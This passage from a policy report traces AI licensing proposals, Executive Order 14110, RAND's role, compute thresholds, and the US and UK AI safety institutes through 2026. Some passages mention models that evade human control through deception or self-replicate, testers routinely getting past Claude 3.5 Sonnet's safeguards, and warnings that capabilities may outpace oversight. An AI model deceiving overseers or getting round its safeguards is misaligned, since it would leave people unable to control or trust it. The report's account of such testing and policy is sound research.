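The requirements for release would be harder to write. Aviation rules can be very exact. A two-engine airliner, once it reaches 400 feet after takeoff, must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. Unusual designs need extra rules, and the Airbus A380 had 32. *Certified Safe* offers no comparable list for AI. It suggests that regulators start with broader principles while they have little experience, and warns that very specific rules could miss important dangers while giving an illusion of safety.

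Each requirement would also need a reliable test. A good test passes models that meet the requirement and fails models that do not. Even small errors add up when there are many requirements. Suppose a licence had 50, and a model that met a requirement passed its test 99% of the time. If the errors were independent, the chance that a fully compliant model would pass every test would be:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

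The regulator would wrongly fail such a model on at least one test about 39% of the time. Lower pass marks would reduce these mistakes but let through more models that should fail.

Developers might also cheat, so the regulator would have full access to the model, observe some experiments and repeat a sample that the developer could not predict. It would also have to confirm that the released model was the one it had tested. If the developer later changed the model to fix a failure, many of the tests would have to be repeated.

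Much of this was not possible in 2024. The report's three urgent recommendations were to improve the tests, to start defining when a model is ready for release, and to get better at tracking and detecting large uses of compute. A licensing agency would need all three to do its job well.

### The arguments against licensing

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime. She feared that it would entrench existing monopolies, and that groups funded by Open Philanthropy were helping to bring this about. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesperson, replied that rules for frontier models would impose "unique hurdles and costs" on companies that already had vast resources. Start-ups building less dangerous systems, he said, would be exempt and so gain an advantage.

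Levine's reply is more convincing for the Romney framework than for the Blumenthal–Hawley one. Leading models cost about $100 million to train by 2024, so few small companies would have come near the Romney threshold of 10^26 operations. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework had no such threshold and could have covered a small facial recognition company. Even a high threshold can hinder competition, because a start-up would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious rival to the leaders. Under the aviation-style scheme, the regulator would also consider an applicant's experience with the process, which would probably favour established companies.

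Jack Clark of Anthropic objected that licensing "looks like picking winners". His objection is hard to dismiss as self-interest, because Anthropic was among the companies most likely to get a licence. Yet *Certified Safe* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the public supporters of approval regulation. An agency that publishes clear requirements and approves everyone who meets them is not picking winners. It comes closer to doing so when the requirements are vague and officials have to use their judgment, as they would in the early years of AI licensing.

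Other objections concern whether licensing could work. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expected restrictions on AI development to backfire. A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as methods improve, because developers can eventually build dangerous models below it. Mistral-7B, released in late 2023, had one fortieth as many parameters as the best model of 2021 but outperformed it on a widely used test. If regulators lower the threshold, they have to examine many more models, including those of smaller companies.

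Open models are especially hard to license because nobody can recall every copy that people have downloaded, whereas an aviation regulator can ground aircraft after finding a fault. An AI regulator would therefore have to be more certain that a model was safe before an open release, and would have to test what users could do by training it further. Researchers and small companies that rely on open models would bear some of the burden. The Romney framework's tiers were a reasonable answer, since they allowed open release of low-risk models, but they too depended on tests that could identify them.

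Supporters of licensing can reply that voluntary testing has the same technical weaknesses and gives the government no power to act on a bad result. This is a strong argument for giving the government power to stop particular releases, as the December 2024 bill would have done. It is a weaker argument for requiring permission for every release, because an agency with poor tests would then delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

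### Why no licensing law passed

Supporters of licensing disagreed about when to require licences and which risks to address, so a bill that satisfied some of them could easily have lost the support of others. Blumenthal and Hawley would have licensed companies whose models resembled GPT-4, while Altman wanted licences only for much more powerful systems. Anderljung and colleagues supported licensing only if other rules seemed inadequate. Romney's group focused on weapons and cyberattacks, while Marcus was also concerned with everyday harms.

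AI had also not caused the kind of disaster that led to drug approval requirements. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a poisonous solvent. Congress had already been considering drug safety legislation, and the deaths pushed it to act the next year. Even then, it gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject a drug. It extended the limit to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects. The case for licensing AI relied on forecasts, and the best-known industry advocate of licensing said existing models did not require it.

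The failure may have had little to do with licensing itself, because any ambitious technology bill was likely to fail in Congress. Congress had not passed a general privacy law even though companies were asking for one, as Senator Chris Coons noted at the May 2023 hearing. Senator Dick Durbin said at the same hearing that the Senate's purpose was to "slow things down".

Romney and his colleagues removed the licence from their own proposal before Congress had voted on anything, so slowness does not explain the change. One clue is the bill's statement that new requirements should not "bar new entrants" and that American developers should keep their advantage over foreign adversaries. Those were among the main worries about licensing, and a review that the government could choose to skip was an obvious way to ease them.

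## The October 2023 US executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, while senators were discussing licensing. An executive order needs no new law. It instructs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. Much of the order dealt with fraud, discrimination, workers' rights and the government's own use of AI. It set agencies more than one hundred tasks for the first year, and the White House (2024) reported that they had completed all of them on schedule. Section 4.2 of the order sets out the duties for developers of frontier models.

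### What developers had to report

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, work in a wide range of contexts, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

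The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to require companies that were developing such models, or intended to, to report on:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for a model's flaws, and what the company had done to make the model safer

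The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order set interim thresholds, which Commerce could change:

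| What the duty covered | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second |

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because they are usually much smaller than chatbots but bear more directly on the design of pathogens. The cluster threshold was very high for 2023. Nvidia's leading chip at the time, the H100, could perform about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision then common in training:

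10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

At a lower precision the chip runs about twice as fast, so a cluster of 50,000 might also have qualified.

The main model threshold, 10^26 operations, was also higher than the computation used to train any model then on the market. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that the first released model to exceed it was xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025, after the order had ended. Companies could still have had something to report before then, because the order covered planned training.

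Section 4.2 required developers to report the results of tests on their models, but did not expressly require them to run any. A company could report an alarming result and release the model the next day, because the section gave the government no power to refuse a release, delay it or attach conditions to it. Stronger rules might have followed, since the order also directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate models that could help people make weapons.

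### The legal basis and the stated reasons

Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. The stated aim was to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" for defence and critical infrastructure such as power grids. A separate provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies relied on emergency powers against cyberattacks.

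The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that Biden had overreached in using the Defense Production Act. In its view, Congress wrote the act for narrower purposes, and earlier presidents used it for shortages and other problems in the supply of physical goods. This objection would have been much stronger against a licensing system than against a reporting requirement, because the act explicitly allows the government to gather information from industry, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey manufacturers. No court ruled on the question before President Donald Trump revoked the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* dates the revocation to 20 January 2025.

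The order opens by describing AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". Its purpose section lists fraud, bias, disinformation, job losses, weaker competition and risks to national security. It mentions neither extinction nor future generations. The order's example of a model that escapes human control comes closest to the longtermists' main worry, but the order presents this as a risk to security and public safety.

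### RAND's part in the drafting

The best-known account of RAND's role is Brendan Bordelon's December 2023 article in Politico. Bordelon relied on an unnamed AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to a summary by Best of AI. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, acknowledged days before the signing that RAND was helping the White House draft the order. Senator Ted Cruz, citing Politico, later wrote that Jeff Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4.

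RAND said it had made initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions, which suggests that it supplied some of the ideas as well as the wording. Its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said its purpose was to do research and share it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Politico's unnamed researcher, quoted by Liberty Nation, said RAND was running an "influence operation" if it had first recommended key provisions instead of helping officials write down their own ideas.

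RAND later gave a narrower account in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI*, where a spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked for it. This is consistent with the recording if Matheny was telling staff about his colleagues' work. It is still unclear how much of the final text came from RAND, because neither RAND nor the White House has published the drafts.

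Some RAND employees were uneasy. Bordelon told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that his sources were worried about the link to effective altruism combined with Open Philanthropy's money. He said it was not unusual for officials to move from the White House to a think tank that advises it.

### Did the order adopt all six of Alstott's recommendations?

Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024, giving RAND two weeks to explain its role, name the staff who had advised on the order and list its federal grants for work on AI or misinformation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter is unreliable in places. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, although Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna finance it. He described Matheny as a current trustee of the body that oversees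 Anthropic, but Anthropic has said that Matheny stepped down in December 2023. He also described section 4 as a plan to control speech, but its provisions on AI-generated content mainly call for technical guidance and for labels on the government's own material.

His most specific claim was that the order "captures all six" recommendations that Alstott made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the signing. Alstott (2023) presented them in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* as his own views, not RAND's. The table compares the recommendations with the order.

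| Alstott's recommendation | What the order contained | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of large clusters report them, secure them and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Owners had to report clusters. The planned checks covered only foreign customers, and there was no security standard for clusters | Partial |
| Make developers protect frontier models from theft, perhaps above 10^26 operations | The same number, but developers only had to describe their security | Partial |
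| Have independent assessors examine frontier models before and during training and before release, and hold back unsafe ones | Developers had to report their test results. There were no independent assessments and no power to hold back a model | Weak |
| Create a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies and agencies that share safety problems | None for AI developers. A health provision called for a system to track clinical errors involving AI | No |
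| Require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to check who their customers are | A framework to encourage such checks, which federally funded life scientists' suppliers would have to follow | Partial |
| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework, with no length specified | Partial |

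Cruz's claim therefore misdescribes the text. The order dealt with the subjects of five recommendations but adopted none of them in full, and it left out the safe harbour for AI developers. The largest change was to the independent assessments, which Alstott had compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. They would have worked much like the licensing that Matheny had supported in April. The cluster rule was also looser, with a threshold that would take five to ten times the 10,000 advanced chips in Alstott's example to reach.

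### How much influence RAND had

RAND had better access to the drafters than almost any other outside group. Matheny and Alstott had come to RAND from the Biden White House in 2022. Matheny had also recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to the White House, where Buchanan was special adviser on AI when the order was written. Unlike the Horizon fellows, whose work on bills is undocumented, RAND staff reportedly wrote draft text.

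The timing is also consistent with influence, though the September testimony is weak evidence. The White House had said in July that it was preparing an executive order. By September, Alstott may have been telling senators about ideas he had already discussed with the drafters, so his testimony could reflect the draft rather than have shaped it. Matheny's June testimony is better evidence, because he proposed that companies report training runs above 10^26 operations.

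That number is the closest match in wording, but several people could have chosen it independently because it was a round figure somewhat above the compute of any existing model. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested it, by November 2023 at the latest.

The four subjects on which companies had to report tests more likely came from the voluntary safety commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the White House in July 2023. The White House published these as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies promised to test for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the effects of tool use, and the ability of models to copy themselves. The order listed these subjects in the same sequence but left out a fifth, societal risks such as bias. The companies also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities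 with governments. The order made part of a voluntary promise mandatory, as the Associated Press noted in a story carried by Fortune (2023).

Longtermist-funded groups could still have had an earlier influence, since their staff helped write the May 2023 paper on dangerous capabilities, which covered self-replication. But the companies had adopted the idea before it appeared in the order.

White House officials also had priorities that RAND had done little to shape. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work, had spent years criticizing social media companies. In the spring of 2023 he met Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that Reed had helped to set up. Harris and his colleagues warned him about software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. In *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico profile, Reed said the White House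 worried about homemade biological weapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do". Biden had seen faked images of himself and his dog. Reed said the president grew more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine.

Civil rights groups and trade unions also pressed the White House, wanting it to address existing harms. According to *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023), former president Barack Obama met AI executives and congressional leaders on the administration's behalf, and the Commerce and Homeland Security departments led the work on national security recommendations. Similar ideas were common in Congress. Before Alstott spoke at the September hearing, Senator Mitt Romney listed proposals he had already heard, including tracking powerful chips and having experts test new models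 before release (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023).

RAND probably helped design the reporting system, including its thresholds and the duty to report clusters. The White House would very likely have issued an order without RAND, and it would probably have asked for test results, because the companies had already agreed to much of this. The order did not include RAND's more ambitious ideas, which would have let someone other than the developer hold back a model.

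### The proposed reporting rule

The Commerce Department began collecting reports under the Defense Production Act in early 2024. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. The rule would require companies to report every quarter whether they had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send them questions about security and testing, and they would have 30 days to answer.

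The proposal raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, so the bureau was already using its power to adjust the thresholds. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. The rule would have added no duty to test and no power over releases. The bureau had not finalized it when Biden left office.

### The case for compute thresholds

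*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the fullest defence of thresholds like the order's. They argue that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. Outsiders such as cloud companies can help to verify a developer's figures, and developers cannot easily use much less compute without weakening the model. A high threshold also excludes small companies and most academics, who cannot afford that much compute.

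Heim and Koessler see the threshold as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They think regulators should then use other evidence, such as tests of dangerous capabilities, to decide what precautions are necessary. The 2023 order came close to this, because the developer of a harmless model that crossed the threshold only had to write a report.

### The case against them

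Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to work. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B. The comparison is striking because Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters, but parameters are not compute. Llama 3 8B read far more text. Using the formula C = 6 × N × D:

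Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, not a twenty-second, which is still a large reduction for models released about seven months apart. Hooker recommended thresholds that change over time and risk measures that do not depend on compute alone.

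Faster progress in training methods makes the problem worse. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued for three years after the order, there would be 36 ÷ 8 = 4.5 halvings:

10^26 ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP

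A model as capable as one at the order's threshold would then need less than a twentieth of the compute, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is uncertain, and each halving could plausibly take from 5 to 14 months. At 14 months, the same model would still need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

Later work suggests that small developers benefit less than these figures imply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested individual innovations and found that much of the past gain came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, and that progress for small models had been far slower than usually estimated. This makes it less likely that a small group could soon train a model from scratch that matches a frontier model.

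Such a group may not have to start from scratch, however. In distillation, developers train one model on the answers of a stronger one. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues took an existing open model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Even at the chips' full theoretical speed, the additional compute would have been at most:

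16 × (26 × 60 seconds) × 10^15 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about one four-millionth of the order's threshold, yet the new model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The researchers focused on reasoning problems and started with a capable model, so the result does not show that distillation can copy every ability of a stronger model. But the order did not say whether developers should count the compute used to train the stronger model, which they could not calculate without the records of the company that trained it.

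In the same paper, the researchers improved the model's answers by making it reason for longer, which uses more compute each time someone asks a question but no more in training. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rules based on training compute become less useful if progress comes increasingly from compute used after training. Later that year, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch expected this to be temporary, because OpenAI had put more effort into a later stage of training that it had not yet scaled up as far.

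A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number, about 14 to 16 a year. This would keep regulators focused on the frontier but drop older models from the rules even if they were still dangerous.

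*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, suggests a larger change. The rules would apply to companies, such as those that spend above a set amount on AI research and development, instead of to individual models. A company could then not avoid the rules by splitting its compute between training and use. The approach would still miss a small developer that distilled a dangerous model cheaply.

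These weaknesses matter more for licensing than for reporting. Regulators can change a crude reporting threshold as they learn from the reports, but developers who stay below a licensing threshold may face no check at all.

### The US AI Safety Institute

On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute in a speech in London. The order had directed NIST to write guidance on testing but had not mentioned an institute. Britain had announced its own institute the week before, which makes it a more obvious model than the proposals American policy groups had published that year, none of which included an institute.

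The Commerce Department placed the institute within NIST. Its job was to test advanced models, develop methods and guidelines for testing, and study ways to reduce the risks. In February 2024, the department also set up a consortium of about 200 companies, universities and other organizations to support the work, Nover reported in *Biden preaches AI safety*. That July, the institute published voluntary draft guidelines on how developers could keep people from misusing dual-use foundation models.

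Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, slightly less than Open Philanthropy gave RAND in October 2023. The small budget made the choice of staff more important, and the longtermist network was visibly represented among them. The institute's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center, where the team that became METR started. Christiano gave up a seat on Anthropic's oversight trust to take the job. His appointment is evidence of the network's access and of shared expertise, since few people outside the companies had tested frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

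The institute needed the companies' consent to access their models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It could suggest safety improvements, but the companies did not have to accept them.

The first published evaluation, done jointly with the British institute, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers examined its biological knowledge, cyber and software skills, and safeguards. In most cases, the American testers got around the built-in safeguards they tested and obtained answers the model should have refused to give. The testers evaluated the model before its release but published the results in November, about four weeks after it.

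In December the two institutes reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best other model they had tested. Such results showed officials how quickly a dangerous skill was improving, which a compute figure could not have shown. Both institutes described their findings as preliminary, and neither said in its report whether the model was safe to release.

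Because Biden's order had not created the institute, the revocation did not abolish it. The Trump administration kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

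## The UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2026

Seven months before Britain announced the first national AI safety institute, its government planned no new AI legislation or regulator. It set out this position, which differed from the EU's, in a white paper of 29 March 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Government Adopts a Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*. The BBC's *UK rules out new AI regulator* reported that existing bodies, such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Competition and Markets Authority, would apply existing laws. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, told the BBC that the plan left "significant gaps" because it initially created no legal obligations.

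The government promised a taskforce on foundation models in its March 2023 budget and provided an initial £100 million in April. The Foundation Model Taskforce was modelled on the team that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. It was mainly meant to build the country's own capability in foundation models and to help industry and public services adopt them safely. The budget came a week before the Future of Life Institute's open letter, so neither the letter nor the policy papers that followed could have prompted the taskforce's creation, though they could have affected its work.

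The taskforce's purpose changed over the summer of 2023. In June Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth was a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, and in April he had written in the Financial Times that companies should slow down the race to "God-like AI". By September the taskforce was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and was recruiting researchers to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

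### What longtermist-funded groups had proposed

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had been advising the government on extreme risks for two years. Its 2021 report *Future Proof*, written by Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, recommended that the government follow AI research more closely and bring in more technical experts. In 2022 the centre responded to a government review of computing by proposing the monitoring scheme that the Future of Life Institute later recommended to others.

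Britain did much more to track AI's progress than to oversee the use of computing power. The taskforce brought in technical experts to follow AI's progress. The government also decided to supply more computing power. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for researchers that ministers had announced in September 2023. The government did not go on to pass a law requiring companies to report large training runs.

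The early proposal that most closely resembles the institute is a 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They wanted governments to do their own measurements of AI systems' capabilities, so that officials would not depend on companies for information. Whittlestone later led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, so the idea is connected to a company as much as to a think tank.

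The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Oxford and received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. Its researchers helped write "Frontier AI Regulation", but that paper came out in July, after Hogarth's appointment. The British government adopted only the testing that the paper proposed, and did not make it compulsory.

These groups had more visible success in supplying people. Jade Leung, who had helped found GovAI and then worked on governance at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer. In September 2026 the government promoted Leung to vice-chair and added a second post as security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

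Paul Christiano, who later joined the American institute, advised the taskforce in 2023. Byline Times (2023) reported that when Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Christiano worked at OpenAI, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and was living with the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which the British government had named as one of its technical partners.

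### Why Sunak changed course

In September 2023 Politico reported that "Silicon Valley doomers", many with links to effective altruism, were shaping Sunak's plans for AI. A month later, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, it wrote that researchers affiliated with the movement "now largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The second article offers no evidence for this claim because it is about the United States.

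The careers of Leung and Christiano support a weaker version of the claim. But the taskforce's advisory board also included the deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Both would have understood, without longtermist advice, why the state might want to know whether a chatbot could help with a cyberattack.

Company leaders also had direct access to Sunak, and some had it earlier. Matt Clifford, an investor who chaired the government's research agency ARIA, had arranged for Sunak to meet Sam Altman of OpenAI before Sunak became prime minister. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). In May that year Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to Downing Street together (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). The public statement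 about the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed.

Policy did not change immediately. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward 2023), published a week after the meeting and a day after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, still called the government "keenly light touch". On 12 June Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. Voluntary access, the main feature of the future institute, therefore came out of talks between the prime minister and the companies.

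The companies are not an entirely separate explanation. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Amodei had once shared a home with Karnofsky. Clifford helped organize the Bletchley summit for Sunak. Hassabis and another DeepMind co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, as the campaign group The Citizens pointed out in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023).

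Other advisers cared more about strengthening the British state than about making the distant future safer. James Phillips, a former Downing Street science adviser, argued in a March 2023 essay that Britain should build enough public expertise to help keep very advanced AI under the control of democracies. In June the Tony Blair Institute proposed "Sentinel", a national laboratory that would research and test advanced AI and could later support a regulator. The eventual AI Safety Institute closely matched this proposal. The Tony Blair Institute's best-known donor is Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, who is not a longtermist funder.

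Sunak also had diplomatic reasons. The United States had the leading companies and the EU was writing the main law, but nobody had yet convened governments to discuss the most capable models. He first announced plans for a summit in June, around the time he visited the White House, when the extinction statement was still in the news, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

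Because so many people were asking for similar things, the institute's creation cannot be credited specifically to longtermist-funded groups. The case that they shaped its agenda and staffing is stronger. Even the word "frontier" in the taskforce's new name is uncertain evidence of their influence, because four AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month that "Frontier AI Regulation" appeared and two months before the taskforce was renamed.

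### The Bletchley summit

Sunak announced the institute in a speech on 26 October 2023, in which he warned that humanity could completely lose control of AI to a "superintelligence" and might go extinct as a result. No head of a major government had stated the longtermists' main worry so plainly before. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for the prime minister.

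Two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak was asking other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". At the summit on 1 November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration that referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not commit them to pass any laws.

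The UK government said on the second day that the institute's mission was to prevent "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Hogarth stayed on as chair. The institute's first task was to prepare to test new models, including open-source ones, before their release, so that developers would not be "marking their own homework". Ministers also wanted it to produce tools for checking training data for bias, which was closer to the concerns of civil rights groups than to those of longtermists.

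Some in government thought the emphasis on safety had gone too far. A government witness told a parliamentary committee that the taskforce and the summit had heavily stressed the government's message about safety, and that ministers should give innovation equal emphasis.

### How the institute tests models

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A developer that agrees to a test gives the institute access to a model, usually for a limited time before release. Staff then use several methods:

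- They put large sets of questions to the model, for example on biology or chemistry.
- They give it tools and set it tasks that take many steps, such as breaking into a practice computer network.
- They try to get around its safeguards.
- They compare people who use the model for a task with people who do not, to see how much difference it makes.

The institute tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to do about it.

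In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They divided up the subjects, ran their own experiments and compared the results with those of older models. On cybersecurity tasks that the British testers rated as apprentice level, the new model succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 29% for the best older model. On software engineering tasks, the figures were 66% and 64%. These small differences suggested steady progress rather than a sudden jump. Both teams found that they could routinely get around the safeguards.

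Such a result does not show how much harm the model would cause. A model that solves a third of the practice tasks might fail against a real network with active defenders, or it might do better with an expert guiding it.

The institute had unusually large resources for this work. The taskforce's initial £100 million was more than ten times what Congress provided for the American institute in 2024, although it was meant to cover more than one year. By 2025 the British institute had over 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute attracted these staff even though it paid less than private companies. It also reports that other national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running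 tests, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

The institute's share of the money announced in late 2026 is less clear. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the budget provided another £500 million, but this also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

### What it found in 2026

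Much of the recent work of the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, concerns computer security. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that its pre-release tests have uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute has also measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

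This finding limits what testing before release can achieve. If the institute discovers a dangerous cyber skill in a closed model, its developer can restrict access or add safeguards. But an open model may have a similar skill within about half a year, so the test is most useful as a warning that gives defenders a few months to repair their systems.

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain". Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, called the institute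 a "global asset" and credited Sunak with creating it. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

### From safety to security

The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, under the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's the previous July. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do, and that its staff were "not looking into freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute focused on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

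The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team at the institute that would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. It also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The government was therefore seeking investment from a company whose models it also needed permission to test.

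AI Now, an American research institute critical of large technology companies, objected to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It argued that weaknesses in advanced AI models make them a risk to national security when governments use them for defence. AI Now feared that security, which Kyle had presented as a reason to study AI, would be used to justify buying it.

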